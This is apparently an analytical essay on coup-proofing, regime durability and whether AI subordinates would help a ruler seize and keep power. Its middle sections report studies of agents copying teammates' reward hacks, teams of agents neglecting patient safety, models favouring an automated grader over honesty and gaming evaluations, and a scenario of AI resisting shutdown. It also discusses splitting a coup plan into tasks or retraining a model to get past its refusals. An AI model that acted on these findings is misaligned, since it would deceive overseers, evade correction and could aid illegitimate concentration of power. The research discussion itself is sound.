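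In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his forces to disperse the crowds, but as the protests spread across the country the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a summary military trial ended in his execution. Svolik uses the case to illustrate defeat by the masses, but the army's refusal decided the outcome. This suggests that Svolik's figure of 68% for insiders understates how much dictators depend on people inside the regime.

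### What coup-proofing does to an army

Rulers can make coups harder by promoting officers for loyalty, restricting communication between branches of the forces, or building up rival armed organisations to balance the regular army. Researchers call these measures coup-proofing, and the last of them counterbalancing. Jonathan Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) explains that counterbalancing weakens an army because it diverts resources from the regular forces, and because the obstacles that stop units from coordinating a coup also stop them from coordinating an attack.

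Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested this with data on coup-proofing and battle outcomes. The more a country had coup-proofed its forces relative to its opponent, the worse they performed. Pilster and Böhmelt attribute this to poorer leadership, less initiative among soldiers, and trouble coordinating units. Part of the relationship could have another cause, since a poor or divided country may have both a weak army and a ruler who fears it.

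Researchers disagree more about whether counterbalancing (dividing the military) prevents coups. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, found that both counterbalancing and generous military funding deter coup activity. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) cites a later study that found no effect of counterbalancing on either the risk of an attempt or its outcome. If that study is right, some rulers have weakened their armies without protecting themselves from coups.

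*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers who can no longer rely on their armies seek substitutes in alliances or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both are risky, because an ally is another centre of power that can withhold its support, and pursuing such weapons may provoke an attack.

An army is harder to replace when the threat is domestic. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, and no more likely when it was low. Many of these regimes had well-armed special units that could have fought rebels. Powell's explanation is that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send them away from the capital.

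An agent that has removed its rivals needs no army fit to fight another state, so it avoids most of the battlefield harm that comes from favoring loyalty over competence. But Powell's results suggest that it would hesitate to send its best forces to police its new subjects. It also loses the foreign enemy that, according to McMahon and Slantchev, helps keep soldiers loyal.

In the opening calculation, sole control yields 100 a year, and cutting the yearly risk of falling by one percentage point is worth about 10 of that. Replacing the 90% adviser with the 70% one cuts the risk by about four points per challenge. If a challenge comes one year in four, that is one point a year, so the ruler would give up about a tenth of the value of sole control to make the replacement. The earlier example left only 30 a year for all holding costs, so the losses from mediocre staff could use up a third of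 that.

### Rulers who keep able people

Some autocrats have found ways to employ able people without being overthrown by them, such as consulting several at once. Egorov and Sonin show that a ruler with two advisers can safely appoint more competent ones, partly because two judgements contain more information than one and partly because each adviser is unsure what the other will do.

In the earlier example, an offer of 5.4 is enough to buy an adviser who is right 90% of the time. Suppose the ruler has two such advisers, who judge independently, and takes precautions if either gives a warning. The smallest offer that buys betrayal rises to about 135 if each adviser expects the other to be honest, because a lie then succeeds only when the other has misread the situation. If each expects the other to lie, 5.4 is again enough. As in Singh's account of coups, the outcome depends largely on what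 people expect of one another, so a ruler has good reason to stop advisers from talking privately. Even with a council, higher stakes push a ruler towards less competent advisers.

Formal rules can reduce the fear on both sides. Svolik argues that no independent authority enforces agreements in a dictatorship, and that secrecy prevents allies from telling an innocent decision from the start of a purge. Politburos and ruling councils with fixed memberships and regular meetings keep the allies informed, so a misunderstanding is less likely to turn into a coup. They also make it obvious when the ruler breaks the rules. Svolik's leading example is the Chinese leadership from Jiang Zemin onwards.

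But a ruler who becomes strong enough can discard such rules. Egorov and Sonin (2024) report that China's government has since removed the restrictions on the paramount leader's power. Such rules make a breach visible, but they restrain a ruler only if someone can still punish the breach.

A ruler who expects to survive losing power can also take the risk of appointing more competent advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned to it at least five times. Deng Xiaoping returned from disgrace to lead China. Egorov and Sonin cite such comebacks as signs of the less repressive path in their model, but they do not compare the ministers of these regimes with those of more repressive ones. Mexico, with its frequent coups, was also not well governed.

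Rival parties can settle into taking turns in power. In a theory that Zanhui Liu, Luo and colleagues presented at the American Economic Association session, two parties must cooperate to run a productive state, and whichever is out of power can withdraw its cooperation. The parties can sustain cooperation in the long run only if power alternates between them. The theory's example is the alternation of Whigs and Tories in England from 1688 to 1830. This arrangement depends on the party out of power having something to withhold, and a ruler who has neutralised every rival will have made sure that nobody does.

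Restoring a rival's strength carries the same risk as letting rebels keep their weapons after a civil war. Paine argued at the same session that a ruler may even prefer to face a revolt now than restore that strength. The form of the concession matters because the danger is smaller if the rival's strength is defensive. A province that can defend its own borders threatens the ruler less than a general with the same number of troops in the capital.

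## Whether AI subordinates would be cheaper and more loyal

In the earlier example, the throne was worth 100 and an able minister would have won a coup 60% of the time, so the ruler had to give the minister 60 in rewards. An AI system that did not want the throne would need no such reward, however able it was. A ruler could fill every post with the most capable systems available, pay only for chips and electricity, and no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence.

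Replacing human subordinates with AI systems works only if the systems follow the ruler's aims where the ruler cannot check, if nobody else can turn them against the ruler, and if they need few people to run, repair and retrain them. If AI staff removed the losses from mediocre officials, which earlier came to about 10 a year, seizing sole control in the opening calculation would be worth about 943 instead of 800. One extra percentage point of yearly risk would cancel that whole gain, so even a small doubt about the systems' loyalty matters.

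### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents follow a rule when breaking it would earn them a pass. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the output the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade.

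Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a further experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one made most of the difference:

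| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the first cheats in teams to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the sentence.

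Catching cheats did not reliably deter other agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

For a ruler, the likeliest damage from this behaviour is bad information. If an automated check passed a false report on grain stocks, every agent that read the record would see that false reports are accepted. The agents in the experiments were only producing what the check accepted, and nothing they did resembled a plot. The ruler could also restart the agents, a remedy that costs almost nothing and does not exist for human officials. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. A fresh agent that received only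 the first one's written notes did so 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

The cheating is not inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. The experiments covered only programming problems, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had misbehaved in a number of cases.

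### When no agent looks after the whole

AI teams can also fail their principal without any agent breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $4,000 each, or $1,080 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept in order to reduce costs.

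A single agent usually favoured catching the sepsis cases, but a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, often did not. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

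Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted less well on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

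Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. In a state, appointing a safety lead would mean giving one subordinate authority over everyone else's work. A ruler who gave a human minister that authority would create a dangerous rival. Giving it to an AI system carries little risk only if the ruler already has good reason to trust that system, so this remedy for careless subordinates makes loyalty more important.

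### Serving whoever does the grading

Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score their answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

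Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different points in one training run. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

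The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. But they show that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people it works for. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, raising the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

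A subordinate like this would be loyal to whoever did the grading. If plotters captured the grading system, or convinced the model that they soon would, the model would have the same reason to serve them as it had to serve the ruler. Like Singh's officers, it would back the side it expected to win. The garrison commander in the earlier example needed a 62.5% chance of success before joining a coup. A model that valued a good grade equally from either side, and feared nothing else, would switch at 50%. Højmark and colleagues did not test a change of ruler, so this argument extends their result well beyond the promise-keeping task.

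They also distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it. The ruler could not detect such a model by watching how it behaved under supervision. It would betray the ruler only when betrayal was safe, like the adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model who is always right.

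### Are more capable agents worse servants?

None of these experiments involved an attempt to take power, and they provide little direct evidence about systems far more capable than today's. A more capable model might notice a faulty test sooner and keep the whole task in mind, but it might also find more flaws in the checks and hide what it had done. The results do not show which effect is stronger. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, but the smallest on the news recommender, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. The trend in o3 came from more training of a particular kind, which is not the same as greater ability.

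In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues from theory that greater ability should not be a problem in itself. In economists' models of agents who know things their principals do not, the agent can earn extra income, called an agency rent, and the principal gets less than a perfect servant would provide. Most of these models assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, and they typically find modest losses. Hanson expects the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal with better agents would lose more to them but also gain more. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom would do better with a less capable agent.

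Hanson was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that people will gradually lose control of the AI they rely on. In Christiano's account, machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of complaints to the police. Systems that seek influence would do well on such measures for as long as that helped them gain influence. An automated law-enforcement system might then start seizing resources and defend itself against attempts to shut it down. Eventually so many systems might fail together that people could not recover.

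Edward V of England, a child monarch like the one in Hanson's argument, was twelve in 1483 when his able uncle Richard became his protector. Within three months Richard had taken the throne. Hanson's argument is strongest where the agent cannot take the principal's place, as when courts protect a child's inheritance from its trustees. No court protects a dictator from his ministers in this way. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo built their model for that situation, and in it more able ministers are more dangerous.

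A ruler whose state ran on copies of one system, more capable than any other, would also face several of the conditions under which Hanson says agents cause more trouble. The copies would be difficult to replace, neither the ruler nor other agents could see what they knew and did, and they could easily coordinate with each other. Hanson is right that cleverness alone does not make a bad servant, but these are about the worst circumstances his theory describes for employing clever ones.

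A ruler might accept this danger knowingly. Suppose an AI system adds 55 to a throne worth 100, as the able minister did, and asks for no reward. The ruler then has 155 if the AI is loyal, but nothing if it secretly wants the throne and takes it. The ordinary minister, who added 30 and cost 20, leaves the ruler with 110. A ruler who cares only about the average result should therefore choose the AI if the chance of betrayal is below 29%. If the AI would add 300, the ruler should choose it at any risk below about 72%. A ruler thus has reason to accept a larger risk from a more capable AI, and the ruler's subjects, who had no say in the choice, would share the consequences if the AI's aims were also hostile to them.

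### The errors of automated surveillance

Even a perfectly obedient system has to work out who the ruler's enemies are. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this creates a dilemma no regime can escape. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A high threshold misses real opponents, while a low one flags innocent people, who then have a grievance and know that obedience did not protect them.

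When real opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than threats. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people. The police must then investigate about a thousand people for each real threat, or ignore the system's results.

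Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because a regime with cheap AI investigators could run a second check on everybody it flagged. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, the number of false alarms would fall a hundredfold.

| Checks a person must fail | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
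|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

In practice the errors would not be independent. The friends and colleagues of the ten plotters may look suspicious to every check, because every check uses the same data on messages and movements. If a thousand innocent people are in that position, they all stay on the list however many times the system checks them. More computing power stops helping once the remaining errors come from the data.

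Unreliable data are the more serious difficulty. People who know which signals the system uses stop giving them, by switching to coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials report what their superiors want to see, hiding incidents when told to keep order and exaggerating threats when told to be vigilant. AI officials would have no careers to protect, so they would have one less motive to distort their reports. But the experiments by Vaid and by Højmark and colleagues suggest they might also report whatever the checks on them reward.

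Repression damages the data further, because frightened people hide their views and the system has less to learn from. A study of censorship in China, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that AI identified material to censor less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was greater in times of crisis, when people show what they really think and a ruler would most need surveillance, and more data did not easily repair it.

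China's health codes show what can follow from a rigid threshold. During the pandemic, green, yellow or red codes on people's phones determined whether they could travel or leave home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no effective way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The economic strain of the lockdowns also pushed the government towards relaxing them, so it is unclear how much the codes contributed. The government survived, and the police later detained some of the protesters.

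Automated surveillance works much better when the target is already known. If the police have a suspect's photograph, a camera network can reliably find that person. A ruler facing a few known rivals would therefore gain more from it than one trying to predict which of a million quiet citizens will join an uprising.

### Who makes the arrests

A regime that has identified its opponents must still stop them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that regimes with unprecedented powers of surveillance still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance may even add to their work, because someone has to act against each additional opponent it identifies.

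After the protests that began in 2022, for example, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that it may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras had not deterred the crowds, and the regime still depended on men who were willing to shoot.

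Robots could take over that work. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists the automation of violence among the ways AI could help authoritarian governments suppress dissent. A robot that obeyed its orders would fire on a crowd when told to, so armed robots would remove the kind of refusal that brought down Ceauşescu. But people would still have to repair the machines, supply parts and keep the power on.

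Imagine a force of 100,000 robots, 2% of which break down each day, and technicians who all stop work at once. The force shrinks like this:

| Days since the technicians stopped | Robots still working |
|---|---|
| 7 | 87% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 90 | 16% |

Soldiers who refuse to shoot can decide a crisis within hours. The technicians' strike would eventually be just as effective, but after a week the ruler would still have 87% of the robot force. Ceauşescu fell about a week after the first protests, whereas an uprising that relied on this strike would have to last for months while robots hunted its organisers. If one technician can look after fifty robots, the ruler would need only 2,000 technicians, few enough to pay lavishly or watch individually. Each would matter more than an ordinary soldier does now, so they would have some bargaining power until machines could do the repairs as well.

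Automated enforcement would also shift most of the harm from surveillance errors onto the people wrongly detained. At present, 10,000 false alarms burden the police and may provoke unrest that the army is reluctant to suppress. With enough obedient robots, a ruler could detain all 10,000 people and worry much less about the reaction. The dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would then be much milder for the ruler.

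### Systems trained to refuse

Systems with the wrong aims or bad information can endanger a ruler, and some developers also want their systems to disobey a usurper on purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help with actions that would concentrate power illegitimately. Its next sentence, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, is "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." The constitution also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI, including Anthropic's own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

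OpenAI's rules are less direct. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets red lines for every use. They prohibit using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes", and state that humanity should control how AI is used. A model that followed them would refuse much of what a dictatorship needs, but they do not mention seizing power by name. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

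A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between models' behaviour and their developers' published specifications. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's specification prohibited this. Flattery is easy to observe in ordinary conversations, but it is much harder to establish whether a model would refuse to help with a coup, because a test has to use an invented coup and the model may realise this. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. A model could likewise refuse to help with an invented coup because it thinks the testers want it to refuse.

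A usurper might also divide the plan into parts that look harmless. One agent could list broadcasting stations, another could schedule troop movements, and a third could draft an emergency decree. In the sepsis experiment, agents often kept to their own part of the job even when they saw that the whole was going wrong, and they might do the same here. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That rule helps only if the agent handing out the tasks follows it, and a human plotter could hand them out instead.

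The most important limit is that whoever controls a model's training can remove its objections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's own account that it writes the specification, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Anthropic can likewise rewrite its constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. That is reasonable, because the document probably contains mistakes, but it means Anthropic can also change the rule against helping Anthropic seize power. Lawfare makes the related criticism that Anthropic's document does not set out to limit a ruler's power to protect the ruled, as a political constitution does.

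An AI's refusal therefore raises a usurper's acquisition cost only by the cost of the least expensive way around it. If replacing the AI with human supporters would cost 60 and retraining it would cost 5, the refusal adds 5. In the starting case of the opening calculation, where seizing control and sharing power were both worth 800, seizure would be worth 795. If the usurper could neither retrain the model nor obtain another, the refusal would add 60 and seizure would be worth 740.

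Which figure applies depends on who the usurper is. A general whose army rents a model from its developer cannot change the model's training, so its refusal is an obstacle. The head of the developer can change the training, subject to any internal controls the company has. A head of government may be able to force the company to change it, or buy from a more accommodating supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can retrain a model whose weights are public.

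The usurper also has to trust whoever does the retraining, whether people or AI systems. Engineers who can remove a model's objections could instead give it a hidden loyalty to themselves, so they could betray the usurper as palace guards can betray other dictators. They would also learn of the plan before the usurper had any loyal machines, when reporting it could still stop the attempt.

A developer could make its model resist retraining, so that its refusal would be an obstacle even to the developer. This would carry a serious risk, because if the model's values were wrong in a way nobody had noticed, the same resistance would prevent people from correcting them. OpenAI has done the opposite. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Model Spec requires its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag disagreements and any evidence of compromised oversight. A model that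 followed these rules would let a usurper inside the company retrain it, but would first warn people, which would help if the warning reached somebody outside the plot.

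## Whether concentrated power keeps itself in place

A usurper who overcomes every refusal to cooperate must still spend resources every year to keep power, but this waste does not necessarily bring the regime down. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the communists ruled Russia, through a famine and beside a southern neighbour that has become far richer.

Waste brings down a regime only if somebody can act on it. A foreign rival can grow faster and overpower the regime. An insider can take over by offering the ruler's supporters a better deal. Or the ruler can decide that they would benefit from looser control.

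### Rivals who grow faster

Central control can reduce output by a fixed share, and it can also slow growth. A leader with ten times the output of its only rival would still be seven times as large if bad decisions wasted 30% of its output every year, and it would keep that lead as long as both grew at the same rate. If central control instead held the leader's growth to 2% a year while the rival grew at 3%, the rival would double its relative size in about 71 years and catch up after about 236.

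In the 236 years the rival would need to catch up, the leader can copy its inventions or attack while still ahead, as the declining side can in Powell's model. A rival growing at 7% would catch up in 48 years, so the leader is in more danger if it handicaps itself in a technology that is improving quickly.

*AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) models an autocratic government that invests in digital surveillance to stay in power. In the model, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI if the surveillance works well. If the government is bad at extracting data from what people do, deeper authoritarianism goes together with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare.

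Gomes varies the effectiveness of surveillance separately from the degree of authoritarianism. In practice the two are probably linked, since the Chinese evidence on censorship suggests that repression makes AI less accurate. A regime that tightened its control could then move from the prosperous case to the poor one. But the model settles into a steady state in both cases, so the poor regime is not heading for collapse. It would fall behind any neighbours it had, but if it had none it could stay poor.

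The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013). In their evolutionary model, societies come into conflict and the more powerful states have the advantage. Where outsiders have little influence, one state tends to end up in control as a hegemon. In an example where institutions differ in how exclusive they are, the hegemon sets inefficiently high taxes, pays its officials well and leaves its subjects worse off than they need be. Conflict favours states that can mobilise resources, and heavy taxes help with that even when they make people poorer. Since the model predicts an inefficient hegemon, the inefficiency is not a sign that the hegemon is about to fall.

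*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of agrarian states in the Old World, is less favourable to hegemons. Its largest states have few rivals able to invade them but do not last correspondingly long. About 30% of the simulated states, including all of the largest empires, collapse from within, and other states annex the rest. They collapse because their populations grow until more people want elite positions than there are positions to fill. The first states take around 500 years to reach that point, while their successors start with more people and last only about 200.

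The simulation applies this mechanism to every agrarian state, so it cannot show that internal collapse is unavoidable. A state run by AI might have no human elite that could become overcrowded. Some people would still be disappointed, but their disappointment would matter less if the state did not need their work.

### How long rulers and regimes last

Small differences in yearly risk become very large over long periods. If the risk is the same every year, regimes survive as follows.

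| Yearly risk of falling | Still standing after 100 years | Still standing after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Samuel Arbesman found that the lifetimes of about forty ancient empires roughly fitted a constant risk of collapse, so an empire that had stood for three centuries would be no more or less likely to fall than a new one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that the risk rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off, though a few states lasted for millennia. Their study covers 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. In another study, mentioned in Resilience, the average polity lived for 201 years, which would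 correspond to a constant risk of about 0.5% a year.

Neither pattern suggests that states became more secure the longer they survived. But all these states had mortal rulers and human armies, and most had neighbours. Their record is a good guide only to what happens under those conditions.

Individual rulers fall much more often than states do. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, describes joint work on the emperors of China from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, a risk of about 7% a year, and the risk did not change with time on the throne. In Svolik's account, by contrast, established autocrats become safer as they gather power. Perhaps some emperors did too, but this was offset by a growing risk of death as they aged. Roman emperors were in even more danger from other people. Of 69 rulers, 43 died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle with a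 foreign enemy, according to research cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*.

The empires outlived most of these men. If a ruler lasts about 14 years on average and a state about 200, then at most one change of ruler in fourteen brings down the state. This estimate is very rough and combines figures from different places, but it shows why a palace coup may do little to disperse power: an insider who wants the throne has a strong reason to preserve its power.

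*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* comes closer to measuring how long concentrated power itself lasts. It estimates how often countries move between degrees of autocracy and democracy, then simulates their futures. In the simulations, the median full autocracy takes 69 years to become democratic, and the median full democracy takes 244 years to become autocratic. These figures don't count one autocrat overthrowing another as the end of an autocracy. Autocracy appears to be less durable than democracy, but these countries could all see and copy democratic neighbours, and the subjects of a world regime would have none to copy.

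AI subordinates might remove the threat from insiders but leave other threats in place. If a regime's yearly risk of falling were 5%, and insiders accounted for 68% of that risk, as in Svolik's data on dictators, removing the insider threat would leave a yearly risk of 1.6%. At that rate, only a fifth of regimes would survive a century. To lower the yearly risk from 5% to 0.1%, a ruler would have to eliminate 98% of it, including the risk from uprisings, accidents and mistakes as well as coups.

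However, an average risk is a poor guide to the chance of a very long-lived regime. Suppose a future world regime is equally likely to face a yearly risk of ending of 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, and at that rate fewer than one regime in a hundred would last a millennium. The actual chance of lasting that long is about 45%, nearly all of it from the 0.01% case. The most important question is whether anyone could build a regime with a risk that low, and the history of ancient empires can hardly settle it.

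### What happens when the ruler dies

Rulers have had the least success in reducing the risk of death. Several Chinese emperors tried elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably toxic. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also mentions Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, who spent millions of the state's money on life extension work that reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

Rush pointed out in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship can expect a succession crisis, and that the prospect of one affects the regime long beforehand. An heir strong enough to take over smoothly is also strong enough to take over early, so a ruler has reason not to prepare one. Rulers have the same problem with their armies, known as the guardianship dilemma, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him.

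Milder rulers followed both Stalin and Mao. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. But Khrushchev and Deng did not win power by promising this. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, accepts that both were more reform-minded than their predecessors, but he thinks prestige, manipulation and coercion decided the struggles, as the title of his book on their rise indicates. If he is right, a hardliner with better connections could have won either contest.

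The economist Bryan Caplan suggests on Econlib why later rulers might still tend to be milder. He writes that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking believers, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. But he calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic.

A ruler's death gives a regime an opening to change, but who uses it, and for what, varies a great deal. A milder successor does not necessarily share power. The political scientist Minxin Pei said in an interview with the Kellogg Institute that China came closest to political liberalisation in 1987. The party purged its liberal chief, Hu Yaobang, at the start of that year, but by the end of it a party congress had installed Zhao Ziyang in his place and Deng had approved a blueprint for reform. The party removed Zhao two years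 later and is still in power. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms led to the end of the regime within a few years.

### Why a ruler may keep control that was not worth seizing

A living ruler may also loosen control because the holding cost is too high. In the opening calculation, with V at 100, r at 0.05, q at 0.02 and S at 40, seizing power was better than sharing it only if the holding cost, h, was below 30. Once the ruler has spent the acquisition cost of 200, keeping control is worth (100 − h)/0.07 and sharing is worth 800, so sharing becomes the better choice once h exceeds 44.

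| Yearly holding cost | Value of seizing control, beforehand | Value of keeping it, afterwards | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 871 | 1,071 | 800 |
| 35 | 729 | 929 | 800 |
| 50 | 514 | 714 | 800 |

A ruler who expected a holding cost of 25 and found that it was 35 would regret the conquest but keep what it had won, because it would give up its gains only if the cost were above 44. Anyone who hopes that the cost of central control will restrain a would-be ruler should therefore make sure that the ruler knows the cost before the conquest.

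The figure of 44 is probably too low, because it assumes that the ruler could return to sharing power as if nothing had happened. The former rivals are dead, dispossessed or dependent, so the ruler would have to make some of the survivors strong again, and they would remember how they had been treated. If shared power carried the same 2% yearly risk as sole control, it would be worth only 571, and the ruler would do better to keep control unless the holding cost exceeded 60. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power after the arrival of very advanced AI may be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The calculation gives one reason for this, since such an agreement is harder to get from someone who has already won.

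Better security also raises the highest holding cost a ruler will bear. If the yearly risk of falling drops from 2% to 0.1% and sharing is again perfectly safe, that limit rises to 59. The effect is far larger for a patient ruler. At a discount rate of 1%, a ruler who faces a 2% risk should share control even at a holding cost of zero, because safe sharing is worth 4,000 and sole control at most 3,333. At a risk of 0.1%, the same ruler should keep sole control up to a holding cost of 56. Technology that protected a ruler from insiders would therefore also weaken the ruler's reason to share control.

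### Which causes of collapse technology might remove

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes could last much longer than they have so far. He writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. If that is right, much of the repression was unnecessary for the regimes' survival, and a ruler with more modest aims could hold power with far less of it than Stalin or Mao used.

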